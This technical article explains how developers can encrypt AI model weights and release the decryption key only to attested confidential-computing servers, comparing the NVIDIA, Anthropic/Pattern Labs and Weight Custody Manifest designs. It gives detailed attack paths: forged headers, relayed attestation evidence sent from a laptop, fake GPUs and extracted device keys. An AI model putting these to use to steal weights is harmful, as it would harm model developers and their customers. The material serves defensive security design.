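| Signature | The developer's signature over the rest of the header |

This adds about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor, or 178 KB for the 707 tensors in Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the largest model that Zhu and colleagues tested.

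Encryption makes loading much slower. In vLLM, a common program for running models, this model took 112 seconds to load encrypted and 7.6 seconds unencrypted. The paper gives an average slowdown of about eight times across six models, but the load times in its table show an average slowdown of about thirteen times. Once loaded, the encrypted model produced text at practically the same speed as the unencrypted one.

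Copying data between buffers and converting it for Python takes up most of the extra time. When the researchers profiled the loading of one 300 MiB tensor, decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds, and copying and conversion took almost all the rest. If the vLLM figures scaled in proportion, a terabyte would take about 28 minutes to load, compared with about three at the speed of the decryption step alone. The gap exists because the developers wrote the prototype for compatibility and have not yet optimised it.

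The measured slowdown also depends on how fast the baseline was. The test server stored its models on a 7,200 rpm hard disk, but the unencrypted model loaded at more than 8 GB per second, which is faster than any hard disk can read. The operating system had presumably kept the file in memory from an earlier run. On a server that had to read a terabyte from a slow disk, encryption would increase the load time by a smaller percentage.

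One drawback for a developer of secret models is that the header is readable, so anybody with the file can see the name and shape of every tensor, which reveals much of the architecture. Another is that the loading software finds the signature-checking key through a reference in the header. If it accepts any key the header points to, an attacker can write a new header that refers to their own key and sign it. The server should instead check the key against a root certificate that the developer installed in advance. A site operator who controls the loading software can also delete its local checks of the conditions in the policy field. Unless the loader runs inside a TEE, only the broker's checks are safe from the operator.

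Zhu and colleagues also let users encrypt only some of the tensors to save time. Encrypting a tenth of them added about 5 per cent to the time it took to save the file. They suggest this could give strong confidentiality if the user picks the proprietary parts, but they measured only time and memory. They did not test whether a thief could use the other nine tenths to retrain the missing tenth. Training is the expensive part of making a frontier model, so the developer should encrypt all the tensors.

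The paper assumes that a trustworthy key broker exists and leaves key distribution out of scope, so CryptoTensors provides a way to store C but doesn't determine which machines get K.

### Where a device key comes from

To wrap K for a particular machine, the developer needs a key that exists only inside that machine. Manufacturers provide one in three main ways.

Chip manufacturers can write a private key into a chip's fuses, tiny elements that can be set only once. NVIDIA does this with its Blackwell data-centre GPUs and says that the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host machine. But the GPU uses this key to sign statements about itself, and a signing key cannot unwrap K. A developer who wants to encrypt K directly to a permanent key in one of these servers therefore needs a different key, perhaps in the CPU or a separate security chip.

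Alternatively, the chip can calculate its keys from a fused secret. Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, built a system of this kind on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar machines. The party distributing the model burns a secret value, the key-derivation key, into the fuses, where only the TEE can read it. The TEE then computes

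device key = KDF(fused secret, label, context)

where KDF is a standard one-way function and the label and context are short strings describing the key's purpose. Changing a string gives an unrelated key. This allows the distributor to change encryption methods later even though it cannot change the fuses. A manufacturer can also feed a hash of the firmware into the calculation, so that a chip with altered firmware gets a different key and cannot open anything wrapped for the original.

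The third way is to keep the decryption key in a separate security chip that uses it on request, such as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) found on most server motherboards. A TPM is cheap, but it identifies only itself, not the processors around it. Unless the software sets up an encrypted channel to the TPM, the unwrapped key also crosses a few centimetres of circuit board, where someone with the right probe can read it.

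All three depend on the chip's owner being unable to extract its secret, even if they are willing to destroy the chip. Researchers have extracted keys from hardware designed to prevent this.

### How the maker's certificates work

The developer can't tell from a public key alone which device holds the matching private key. If a site sends 64 public keys, one might belong to a program on somebody's laptop. The developer would then wrap K for that laptop, and its owner could decrypt the whole model.

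The chip maker's certificates rule this out. The factory issues one for each chip. Usually a factory authority signs it, and the maker's root authority signs that authority's own certificate. The developer checks this chain from the root key down to the chip and confirms that the maker hasn't revoked any certificate in it.

Certificates are public, so the laptop's owner could send a copy of a real one. The developer also has to test whether the machine has the matching private key. If the key is for signing, the developer sends a random number and asks the machine to sign it. If the key is for decryption, the developer encrypts a random number and asks the machine to decrypt and return it.

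Passing these tests shows that the developer is communicating with a genuine chip, but not where the chip is or who owns it. Another customer or a foreign intelligence service can also buy a genuine chip.

### Enrolling a site's servers

Enrolment connects a genuine chip to a known customer. For one of the example sites, it might go like this:

1. The hardware supplier sends the developer the serial numbers of the 64 servers and their chips, separately from anything the customer sends.
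2. When the servers arrive, a technician starts each one with a small enrolment program, which collects the certificates of the CPU and the eight GPUs.
3. The developer checks every certificate chain, tests for the private keys and compares the serial numbers with the supplier's list.
4. The developer adds the public keys to a signed register for that site.
5. If the developer uses permanent device keys to wrap K, it produces one wrapped key for each server and sends the set to the site.

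Without the supplier's list, a dishonest customer could enrol a 65th server and keep it in a laboratory. A dishonest supplier could still help the customer cheat, so the developer may want somebody to count the machines in person.

Step 5 produces 64 wrapped keys per site, one for each server. If the GPUs had keys that could unwrap K, the developer could instead wrap it for each GPU, which would produce 10,240 wrapped keys and take up 2.6 MB. On current systems, it is simpler for the server's CVM to receive K, decrypt the weights and pass them to the GPUs over an encrypted connection.

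Vandenberghe and colleagues avoid certificates by having the distributor load the TEE's software and burn in the secret before the customer gets each device. They state the assumption that nobody interferes before or during this stage, and the scheme is secure only if that holds. This approach is practical when the developer also supplies the hardware, but hard to arrange for servers that a customer already owns.

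The choice between public keys and fused symmetric secrets also affects what the distributor has to protect. A register of public keys contains no secrets, so a thief gains little by copying it. With fused symmetric secrets, the distributor must keep a copy of the secret burned into each device, or at least of the keys derived from it. Anyone who steals that list can unwrap every key the distributor has ever wrapped for the fleet.

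### Static wrapping

With static wrapping, the developer encrypts K to a permanent key in the device. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) describes such a design for phones, vehicles and other small devices in which the CPU and the AI accelerator share memory. To show why these devices need it, Naskar loaded three small models onto an older Jetson board and recovered every byte of the weights by reading the memory from a program with administrator rights, without exploiting any bug.

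Tessera has three layers of keys. The bottom layer is an RSA key pair for the device, with the private half in the chip's fuses. Only a secure enclave, an isolated part of the chip, can use it. In the middle is a random 256-bit AES key for each model. The paper calls it a session key, but it stays the same for as long as the device uses the model, so it corresponds to K. The developer sends it in the form

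B = RSA-OAEP(pk, K ‖ H)

where pk is the device's public key, OAEP is the standard padding, ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and H is the SHA-256 hash of the certificate that the application's publisher uses to sign its code.

The operating system, which an attacker may control, passes B to the secure enclave. The enclave decrypts B and compares H with the certificate of the program requesting to load the model. If they match, the enclave sends K to the decryption circuit over a private on-chip connection, so K never enters the shared memory. The circuit then decrypts the weights 64 bytes at a time as the accelerator fetches them.

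Binding K to an application as well as a device is useful because otherwise any program on the right machine could request the weights. But H identifies the publisher's certificate, not a particular program, so an old version of the application with a known bug and the same certificate passes the check. A developer could fix this by putting the hash of the approved program in B, but would then have to send a new B with every software update.

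Naskar calculates that the chip, which nobody has built, would have a throughput of 22.1 GB per second, or 98.4 per cent of the memory's maximum speed. He based this on timings from ordinary processors. On a laptop processor, producing 64 bytes of keystream took 4.2 nanoseconds, while the memory took 71.6 nanoseconds to respond, so a circuit that started both together would have the keystream ready well before the data arrived. The argument is sound for small devices, but memory in a data-centre GPU delivers several terabytes per second, over a hundred times as much, and would need a correspondingly larger circuit.

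The design would need other changes before it could handle the one-terabyte example. It calculates each counter from the physical memory address of the data:

counter = nonce ‖ ⌊address ÷ 64⌋

The 32-bit address part covers 256 GiB before the counters repeat, and a repeated counter exposes weights in the same way as a repeated nonce. That limit assumes one counter value per 64-byte line, which is what the published formula supplies. But AES produces only 16 bytes from each value, so each line needs four. If the extra values came out of the same 32 bits, the limit would fall to 64 GiB, and each GPU in the example, which holds 125 GB, would need at least two nonces.

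Using physical addresses also requires every device to load the file at the addresses the developer assumed when encrypting it. If the operating system puts the weights anywhere else, they decrypt to nonsense. This deliberately stops an attacker from moving encrypted data around, but it makes it harder to send one ciphertext to 1,280 differently configured servers.

Tessera also has no authentication tags, so someone who can write to the memory can flip chosen bits in the weights without being detected. Naskar calls this the most important gap to close before production.

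Vandenberghe and colleagues built a system that uses another form of static binding and runs on real hardware. They encrypt the model directly under a key derived from the fuses, with no separate K, which makes sense for their demonstration model, which recognises handwritten digits. But if every device has its own secret, each needs its own encrypted copy of the model, so for a terabyte model the developer would use the derived key only to wrap K.

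### Session wrapping

With session wrapping, the server makes a new key pair every time it starts, and the developer's key broker wraps K for that pair:

1. The CVM starts and generates a key pair in its protected memory.
2. The hardware signs an attestation that includes a hash of the new public key.
3. The key broker checks the attestation and wraps K under the new public key.
4. The CVM unwraps K and erases the private key.

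This suits hardware whose fused key can only sign, because the hardware only has to provide a signature. In the procedure NVIDIA describes for Blackwell, a verification service must check signed evidence from the GPU and the CPU before secrets such as model decryption keys can enter the CVM. This normally happens once, at start-up, and doesn't slow down individual queries.

Red Hat has been exploring a similar design with the open-source project Tinfoil. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes shipping the weights inside an encrypted and signed container image, the standard package for server software, so that sites can use the download tools they already have. Once the TEE has proved its state, the model's owner sends it the private key that decrypts the image. If the owner used one key pair for several models, every TEE that received the private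 key could decrypt all of them, so each build should have its own key pair. Red Hat presents the work as exploratory and does not promise to turn it into a product.

### Choosing between the two bindings

| | Static wrapping | Session wrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Offline use | Works indefinitely | Needs a key broker at every start |
| Failed hardware | Developer has to wrap K for the replacement | Replacement can request K once enrolled |
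| Forward secrecy | None | Yes, for the wrapped key |
| Revocation | Cannot recall a wrapped key | Broker can refuse the next request |

The strongest reason to use static wrapping is that some machines have to start without a network connection. Vandenberghe and colleagues built on the earlier WaTZ system but replaced its key-release method, which needed a connection to a trusted party before the model could run. After a power cut at one of the example sites, 64 servers with static keys can start loading the model immediately. With session wrapping, they all have to contact the broker first, so the model stays off if the cut also took down the site's internet connection. An air-gapped site could have its own broker, but that broker would hold K inside the customer's building.

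With static wrapping, the developer has to wrap K for every replacement server. If one server in fifty failed each year, that would be about 26 replacements a year. Each wrapped key is only 256 bytes, but at an air-gapped site somebody has to carry it in. The developer can make this easier by enrolling a few spare servers at each site from the beginning. The developer also has to keep track of broken servers, because one with a dead power supply may still have a working security chip. If a repair firm sells that server on, it can still decrypt the model when combined with the wrapped key and the ciphertext. Under session wrapping, it would have to request the key from the broker again, and the developer could have removed the server from the register by then.

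Forward secrecy means that stealing a long-term key does not expose data encrypted earlier. Static wrapping lacks it, so an attacker can copy B and C now, buy the server second-hand in five years, extract its private key and recover K. Session wrapping protects against this because the CVM erases the private key minutes after creating it. An attacker who steals the attestation key could still impersonate the server in new requests until the developer notices. Forward secrecy also doesn't help if K leaks from any server's memory, since K decrypts every copy of C.

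For the developer, static and session wrapping differ most in revocation. With static wrapping, a customer who stops paying, or a server found in the wrong country, keeps its wrapped key and can continue decrypting that build. The developer can only exclude the device when wrapping the key for the next build. With session wrapping, the broker refuses the next request, although a server that already has K can continue until it restarts or its permission expires. A developer could add a similar control to static wrapping by making the software in the TEE require a new signed permit every month, but the site would then depend on regular deliveries from the developer, because no arrangement can allow both indefinite operation without contact and remote shutoff.

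The developer can also combine the methods if the hardware has a suitable decryption key. It generates two random keys and sets

K = K₁ ⊕ K₂

The combined method wraps K₁ for the permanent device key during enrolment, and the broker supplies K₂ at each start. Someone who uses a stolen attestation key to get K₂ from the broker still can't decrypt the weights without K₁. It has the inconveniences of both methods, because it needs the broker for every start and a new K₁ for every replacement server. It may be worthwhile for the most valuable models.

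Session wrapping is the better choice for most of the example's 20 sites, because they have network connections and the developer will want to be able to revoke their access. Static wrapping makes sense for air-gapped sites if the developer accepts that it can't revoke a build after delivering it.

### One key for everybody, or one per customer

The developer also has to decide whether to encrypt a build with one model key or a different key for each customer. With one key, it stores one terabyte of ciphertext, and all 20 sites can download from the same mirrors. Using a different key for each customer produces 20 different ciphertexts.

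| | One model key | One per customer | One per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext for the developer to store | 1 TB | 20 TB | 1,280 TB |
| Ciphertext at each site | 1 TB | 1 TB | 64 TB |
| Wrapped keys in total | 1,280 | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Servers whose files a leaked key opens | 1,280 | 64 | 1 |

Twenty terabytes fits on one large hard disk, and encrypting 20 copies would take about an hour at the decryption speed measured for CryptoTensors. The main drawback is that customers can no longer share mirrors. Using a separate key for each server is much less attractive, because each site would have to download and store 64 copies.

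Every customer's ciphertext contains the same weights, so separate keys don't limit the damage from a leak as they do in most uses of encryption, where each key protects different data. A thief who has one customer's key and files has the whole model, even though the other 19 customers' files are still unreadable.

Separate keys for each customer still help in some common cases. A thief who steals only a shared key can use it to decrypt ciphertext from any site or a public mirror, but a thief who steals one customer's key also needs that customer's terabyte of ciphertext. If a customer's key appears on the internet, the developer knows which site to investigate and can re-encrypt the files for 64 servers instead of 1,280. Separate keys also help protect customers who have fine-tuned the model on their own data. Their versions may contain information about that data, which a shared key stolen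 from another customer would expose.

In a format like CryptoTensors, the developer could give each customer a different master key and header without re-encrypting the tensors. This would add only a few megabytes. But the tensor keys would be the same for everybody, so a thief who opened one customer's header could use the keys inside to decrypt any other customer's copy. To separate customers properly, the developer has to encrypt the tensors again with different keys for each customer.

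A leaked key can identify the customer, but leaked plaintext weights cannot, because every customer's copy is identical. The developer could make the copies distinguishable by watermarking them, which hides a recognisable pattern in a model's weights or behaviour. Zhu and colleagues point out that a watermark may help detect a theft but does not stop the thief from using the model. Giving each customer's copy its own watermark would also create 20 builds, each with separate hashes, signatures and approval.

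On balance, a separate key for each customer is worth the extra storage, especially for sites with static wrapping, because they keep their wrapped keys permanently. If customers shared a key, the security of the developer's best-controlled customers would depend on the least controlled one.

### What a quantum computer would break

A large enough quantum computer could calculate private keys from public ones in RSA and in elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common kinds of public-key encryption. No such machine exists yet, but an attacker can store wrapped keys and ciphertext now and decrypt them if one is built. How much this matters depends on how long the weights stay valuable. A model from 2026 may be of little commercial interest by then, but it could still be dangerous if misused.

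Tessera's RSA wrapping would fail completely. The attacker would need only the device's public key, the wrapped key and the encrypted weights, not access to the device. Session wrapping with elliptic curves would also fail if somebody had recorded the exchange. Erasing the session's private key would not help, because the quantum computer could recalculate it from the public key.

Symmetric encryption resists quantum attacks much better. The best known quantum attack reduces the strength of a 256-bit AES key to roughly that of a 128-bit one, which is still far too strong to break. The AES-256 encryption of the weights would therefore survive, as would wrapping under a 256-bit symmetric key, which is how CryptoTensors protects its tensor keys. However, a quantum attacker could break Ed25519, CryptoTensors' default example of a signature method, and then forge headers. Vandenberghe and colleagues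 exclude quantum attacks from their analysis. Their fused secret is symmetric, but their 128-bit keys leave a smaller margin than 256-bit keys would.

Replacements for RSA wrapping already exist. In 2024 NIST standardised ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on a secret key that is designed to resist quantum computers. With the middle of its three sizes, each device needs 1,088 bytes, plus about 40 for K encrypted under the agreed key. The total for the example fleet is 1.4 MB, compared with 0.33 MB for RSA, still negligible beside the weights.

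Changing over is easy for session wrapping, since the keys are temporary and the developer only has to update the software in the CVM and the broker. The developer can replace the attestation signatures a little later, because forging one in the future wouldn't reveal a key that a broker sent years before. But they have to change before quantum computers arrive, because an attacker could then use a forged attestation to request the current key. Static wrapping is harder to fix because a chip with an RSA private key in its fuses keeps that key until the chip is replaced, and any model key wrapped for it in the meantime will be readable later.

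## Releasing the key after the device proves its state

Session wrapping works only if the key broker can distinguish an approved server from a program imitating one. NVIDIA's reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' machines, last updated in June 2026, describes how to make this distinction. It covers inference (running a trained model) inside confidential virtual machines (CVMs). Its *Scope* section excludes fine-tuning and managing large fleets, so a developer with 1,280 servers would have to design part of the system itself.

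Other companies supply many of the parts. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version that uses one product from the security company Fortanix to check attestations and another to store and release keys. The validation used servers with eight 96-gigabyte GPUs each. The combined GPU memory of each server, about 816 GB, is too small for the one-terabyte example, but the architecture also supports GPUs with more memory.

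### Whom the design trusts

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives each party a job and a list of things it must not have. The main entries are:

| Party | What the others rely on it for | What it must not have |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Defining the approved software | The customer's stored data and logs |
| Data owner | Deciding what data goes in and what anyone may log | Plaintext weights and model keys |
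| Platform operator | Launching the CVM correctly and keeping it running | Plaintext weights, model keys and decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the attestation software | Correct measurements and prompt patches | Model keys, unless it also runs the broker |
| Key-release authority | Enforcing the release policy and keeping an audit record | Control of the host or the CVM, by default |

The developer writes the policy for its model key, but the key-release authority runs the service that enforces it. NVIDIA doesn't specify who that authority is, so each deployment has to name one. The security of the weights depends heavily on this choice.

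### One release in order

Suppose a server at site 7 is about to start version 8 of the model.

The developer builds and signs the guest image from which the CVM starts. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, this image should contain little more than the inference server, the attestation client, the start-up programs and the GPU libraries, with remote login switched off. The signature lets the site detect an image swapped in transit. Without remote login, the site's administrators can't log in to the running CVM and copy the weights with ordinary commands.

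The developer encrypts the weights and gives the broker the model key, the release policy and the reference values. Anyone who copies the files from a disk or mirror gets only ciphertext.

The operator launches the CVM. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the CPU encrypts the CVM's memory under a temporary key unique to that CVM. This encryption stops the host's administrator from reading the memory. The hardware and the start-up software also measure what they load, so a change to the kernel, a driver or the inference server produces a different measurement. The broker can therefore detect an altered image, although the operator can still launch one.

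The verifier, the part of the service that checks evidence, sends the CVM a random number, called a nonce, as a challenge. This stops replay attacks, in which an operator records a good answer, alters the server, and then sends the recorded answer again.

The CPU signs a statement about the CVM, and each of the eight GPUs signs a statement about itself. This stops an operator from attaching a fake GPU, or a real one with its protections switched off, and reading the weights from its memory. Intel offers a service that checks both kinds of evidence. For each GPU, its sample result includes whether debugging is off, whether the nonce matches, which driver and firmware are running, and whether NVIDIA has revoked the GPU's certificate (Intel, 2026). One request can cover up to eight GPUs, the number in the example server.

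The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values, which keeps the key from devices that run modified software or have firmware with known flaws. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires the system to fail closed if the evidence or reference values don't match the policy. If the verifier also treats a missing revocation list as a failure, an operator can't bypass the check by blocking the list's download.

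The broker checks who is asking and for which key. Even if the evidence is genuine, it refuses the request when the evidence comes from another customer's server or the request is for a build whose approval has expired.

The broker encrypts the model key so that only the CVM that supplied the evidence can read it. The host carries all of the CVM's network traffic, so its administrator could otherwise copy the key in transit.

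**Decryption.** The CVM decrypts the weights, checks the developer's and approver's signatures, and passes the weights to the GPUs over an encrypted channel. The signature checks stop an operator from substituting a doctored or outdated build. A GPU that passes attestation isn't available for work until a program marks it as ready, according to the documentation for NVIDIA's attestation software. The developer should have a start-up program inside the measured image do this, so that the operator can't skip the attestation check.

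### A sample release policy

NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists the kinds of information that a release request and a policy need, but does not give a finished policy. In plain words, a policy for site 7 might read as follows.

Release the version 8 key for site 7 only if:

1. the approval for version 8 has not expired;
2. the CPU and all eight GPUs have valid, unrevoked certificates, and the site's register lists them as parts of the same server;
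3. the CVM's memory protection is on and its debugging features are off;
4. the CVM's measurement is one of the two on the approved list;
5. the CPU's firmware is no older than the oldest approved version;
6. every GPU is in confidential mode, with debugging off and an approved driver and firmware;
7. all nine signed statements answer a nonce that the verifier issued in the past five minutes and has not accepted before; and
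8. the statements match the public key under which the broker will encrypt the model key.

In all other cases, refuse. Record the time, the server, the policy version and the reason, but no keys, prompts or answers.

Now suppose that one server is running slowly, and an administrator at site 7 adds a remote login program to the guest image to find out why. The server restarts and asks for the key:

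| Check | Approved | Presented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU and GPU certificates | Valid and on the register | Valid and on the register | Pass |
| CVM measurement | 3f9a… or 82d0… | c71e… | **Fail** |
| GPU mode | Confidential, debugging off | Confidential, debugging off | Pass |
| Nonce | Issued in the past five minutes | Issued four seconds ago | Pass |

The broker refuses. The administrator still has a terabyte of ciphertext and a server that can't read it.

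The administrator may have meant no harm, but a measurement is only a hash, so the broker can't distinguish a debugging tool from a program that steals weights, or recognise a security patch. If the developer patches the image and forgets to register the new measurement, the broker will also refuse every server that restarts with the patch. Some changes that look trivial also cause a refusal. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists refusal as the expected result if the number of virtual processors in the CVM differs from the approved build. Twenty sites with slightly different server configurations could need twenty reference values for one image, so the developer has a good reason to insist on a single configuration.

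The fifth condition avoids some of this work by setting a minimum version instead of an exact one, but the policy then accepts future firmware that the developer has never tested.

Old measurements also have to be removed from the approved list. If researchers find a bug in last year's guest image, an operator can start that image, pass attestation with its genuine measurement, and then use the bug to take over the CVM. Deleting the old measurement prevents this, but it also locks out any server that still uses the old image.

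### Binding the evidence together

The policy's last two conditions tie nine separately signed statements to one request and one recipient. Products differ in how they do it. One simple arrangement uses the temporary key pair that the CVM creates for session wrapping. Its public half, pk, is called the transport key, and the CVM computes

b = SHA-256(n ‖ pk)

where n is the broker's nonce. The CPU includes b in its signed statement. The CVM gives b to each GPU in place of the plain nonce, and since NVIDIA's GPUs use 32-byte nonces, a SHA-256 hash fits exactly. The broker computes b for itself from n and pk, checks that all nine statements contain it, and returns Wrap(pk, K).

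To see why pk has to be there, suppose the statements contained only n. The operator of site 7 starts one honest server and connects a laptop to the broker. The attack then takes four steps:

1. The broker sends n to the laptop.
2. The laptop passes n to the honest server, which returns genuine evidence.
3. The laptop forwards the evidence to the broker, along with a public key of its own.
4. The broker finds nothing wrong and encrypts K for the laptop.

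The operator can now decrypt the whole model without breaking any hardware. An encrypted connection between the server and the broker doesn't reliably prevent this, because the CVM also has to prove its state to the people who send it prompts, and they may choose their own nonces. The operator can pose as one of them and submit the broker's nonce.

Including pk in the hash makes relaying evidence harmless, and the host does this every time it carries the CVM's traffic to the broker. If the laptop sends its own public key, the broker computes a different b and refuses to release the key. If it sends the server's public key, it receives a wrapped key that only the server can open.

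Without n, old evidence would stay valid indefinitely. To use it, the operator would need the old CVM's private key, which the CVM should have erased. But if somebody later finds a way to read that CVM's memory, an operator who saved the memory and the evidence could recover the key and use the evidence, even after the developer had removed the server from the register.

The GPUs are harder to bind. If a server sends only CPU evidence, the broker cannot check the GPUs, which will hold the decrypted weights for months. An operator could switch them to a debugging mode and read their memory. GPU evidence alone is also insufficient because the key goes to the CPU first, and the operator could run the software in an ordinary virtual machine and read the key there. Intel describes GPU-only attestation as an incomplete solution.

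The presence of b in both kinds of evidence shows only that all the chips answered the same request. An operator could put a fake device in the server and have it forward requests to a genuine GPU in the next rack. The GPU driver in the CVM has to guard against this by setting up its encrypted channel with the same GPU that signed the evidence. The fake device then relays encrypted weights that it can't read. The broker relies on the driver for this, and only the CPU's evidence shows that the approved driver is running.

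If a separate verifier checks the evidence, an attacker could also relay the token it issues. Intel's service, for example, signs a token containing the results of its check, which the server can send to a broker. If the token doesn't contain b, or the broker doesn't compare it, an attacker can repeat the attack from a laptop with a copied token.

The CVM must also verify that it is connected to the real broker. Otherwise an attacker could set up a fake one and supply a key for a doctored model. The developer can put the broker's root certificate in the measured image, and the signature checks at load provide a second defence.

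All of this assumes that the chips' attestation keys are secret.

### Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, described a similar scheme a year before NVIDIA's document. The paper presents a reference design and discusses its risks, but reports no measurements from a working system.

The design splits the software on each server into a loader and a protected program, called the enclave, that decrypts and runs the model. The loader runs outside the TEE, under the control of whoever operates the machine. It starts the enclave and relays its external messages through a single narrow channel. To get the key, the enclave opens an encrypted connection through the loader to a key management service, and the enclave and the service follow the session-wrapping procedure.

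The service doesn't have to store every model key. The enclave can send a wrapped model key to the service, which unwraps it with a master key that never leaves the service.

The enclave's image contains no secrets, because anyone at the site could inspect it. The model's architecture therefore arrives encrypted along with the weights. This is stricter than CryptoTensors, which leaves its header readable. The same enclave program can also load many different models, so the developer can send out version 9 and a new key without changing the approved measurements.

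Provisioning, the paper's term for adding a build to the system, means encrypting the build with the key management service and putting the ciphertext in ordinary storage. After that, decryption requires permission under the service's policy instead of a copy of the key. The original plaintext is the weak point, because training normally happens outside a TEE and leaves unencrypted files behind. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying these files after encryption or running the last stages of training inside a TEE, so that even the developer's staff never have them.

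Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper differs from NVIDIA's architecture on who should be able to read the enclave's code. NVIDIA lets the parties keep their source code private and agree on signed files and measurements, though it says sensitive deployments may still call for a source review or an outside audit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want everyone involved to be able to inspect the code. They also want the build to be reproducible, so that each party can compile the program and check that it gets the same result. Otherwise, whoever compiles the program could add a hidden function.

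The disagreement matters more to the customer than to the developer. A developer that builds the image itself knows what the image does with the weights. A bank that sees only a measurement knows that the approved program is running, but not whether that program copies the bank's prompts. The bank should ask for the source code or for a review by an auditor it trusts.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

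OPAQUE's open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), puts the release policy in a signed document that accompanies the model. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (September 2026). The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the evidence the hardware must provide. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. It can also link to an OMS signature over the same weights.

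The broker follows much the same procedure as in NVIDIA's architecture, but checks GPU evidence only where the policy requires it. The server must then keep renewing its permission. If it does not renew in time, the specification requires it to stop serving and erase the key.

The broker must also fix in advance which manifest it will accept, and must not take one from the server requesting the key. Otherwise an attacker could write a manifest that approves a malicious program and sign it with two keys of their own.

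Requiring two signatures makes it harder for either party to weaken the policy alone. In a broker with an ordinary settings page, one administrator could add a measurement in a minute. With WCM, adding a measurement presumably takes a new manifest signed by both the builder and the custodian. This is slower in an emergency, when the developer wants every site to switch to a patched image the same day. The two-signature requirement protects against a dishonest custodian only if the custodian can't change the broker's software to ignore the manifest.

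Siddique ran a public example with an approved measurement and an altered one. The broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused the altered one because it wasn't on the manifest's accepted list, as with site 7. But the example uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key in an ordinary program, so it tests only the decision rule. OPAQUE told Help Net Security that it had also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. That is a vendor's account of its own product, and the specification is a developer preview and may change.

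If an approved program has a function for exporting the weights, attestation does not remove that function. Siddique notes that this limit applies to all three designs.

### Who runs the broker in each design

| Design | Who sets the release policy | Who runs the broker |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | The developer | A key-release authority named for each deployment |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | The developer | The developer, on a cloud account, on its own machine or inside the TEE |
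| Agentic AI Foundation (WCM) | The builder and custodian together | The custodian |

NVIDIA promises in its *Conclusion* that the developer controls the keys. But in the procedure in its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer loads the keys and the policy into a key management service on the customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against this kind of arrangement because a host other than the developer can technically decrypt the weights if only software settings protect the key.

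Both statements can be true if the service runs on hardware the customer can't reconfigure. Fortanix offers its products either as a cloud service or on the customer's site, and NVIDIA says the developer should control the policy for the model key in either case. Whether that control is more than a contractual promise depends on who has the administrator password and what it allows them to do.

### Where to put the broker

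For the example fleet, the choice has these effects:

| | At the developer | At a third party | At the customer's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the broker fails | No server at any of the 20 sites can start | No server at any site it supports can start | 64 servers cannot start |
| If the site loses its internet link | Servers cannot start | Servers cannot start | Servers can start, with cached verification data |
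| Air-gapped use | No | No | Yes |
| Who can refuse the next request | The developer | The third party, on the developer's instructions | Whoever administers the site's broker |
| Whose staff could misuse the key | The developer's | The third party's | The customer's |

A failed broker affects only servers that are starting, unless the running ones also have to renew their permission. But the broker is one of several services that have to work at the same moment. Suppose a server needs the broker, a verifier, NVIDIA's verification service and the site's internet link, and that each works 99.9 per cent of the time and fails independently:

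0.999⁴ ≈ 0.996

Servers would be unable to start for about 35 hours a year. Intel's service normally forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, and if NVIDIA's service doesn't respond, Intel issues no token. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, forcing the server to restart attestation. Intel offers a local verifier that doesn't forward the evidence but still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

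Running several copies of the broker would help, and the developer would probably do this better than 20 customers working separately. NVIDIA's version for Kubernetes, a system for managing server software, uses an open-source broker called Trustee. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, the first full release doesn't cover running Trustee with backup copies and leaves that to the operator.

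#### At the developer

This gives the developer the most control, because it sees every request and can refuse any of them. The customer depends on the developer's reliability and goodwill, and also reveals how many servers it has and when they restart.

A developer can run the broker on a cloud account or on its own machines. A cloud account is easier because some cloud companies' key services can already check attestations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the policy to give themselves access. The cloud company could do the same, so if it also runs the servers that hold the model, the developer is relying on the party it wanted to exclude. Running the broker on the developer's own machines avoids this, but the developer then has to write software to check attestations, which is hard to do correctly.

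For very sensitive models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the model. This suits a model that runs on a few servers. If each of the 1,280 servers in the example restarted once a month, the key service would receive about 42 requests a day. If it were kept offline, crashed servers would stay idle until somebody connected it.

#### At a third party

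Having a third party hold the key is a compromise for a developer and customer who don't trust each other. The customer gets some protection against the developer cutting it off without cause, and the developer doesn't have to leave the key with the customer. But the third party's staff become a new risk, and a company that holds keys for many developers is a more attractive target than any single developer.

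The third party can take a smaller role by running only the verifier, as Intel does, so it never holds the model key. But the broker relies on the verifier's answer, so a corrupt verifier can still make the broker release the key to a fake server by approving it. The developer can reduce this risk by also checking the signed evidence itself.

#### At the customer's site

An air-gapped site needs its own broker to use session wrapping. It also needs a local copy of NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data, and that copy goes out of date. In Intel's sample result, the GPU's certificates don't expire until the year 9999, so revocation is the only practical way to withdraw trust in a GPU whose key has leaked. An air-gapped broker will accept that GPU until somebody carries in a new revocation list. The certificates behind the sample's driver and firmware reference values expire in late 2027.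 If a site doesn't replace them by then, its servers will fail attestation even though they haven't changed.

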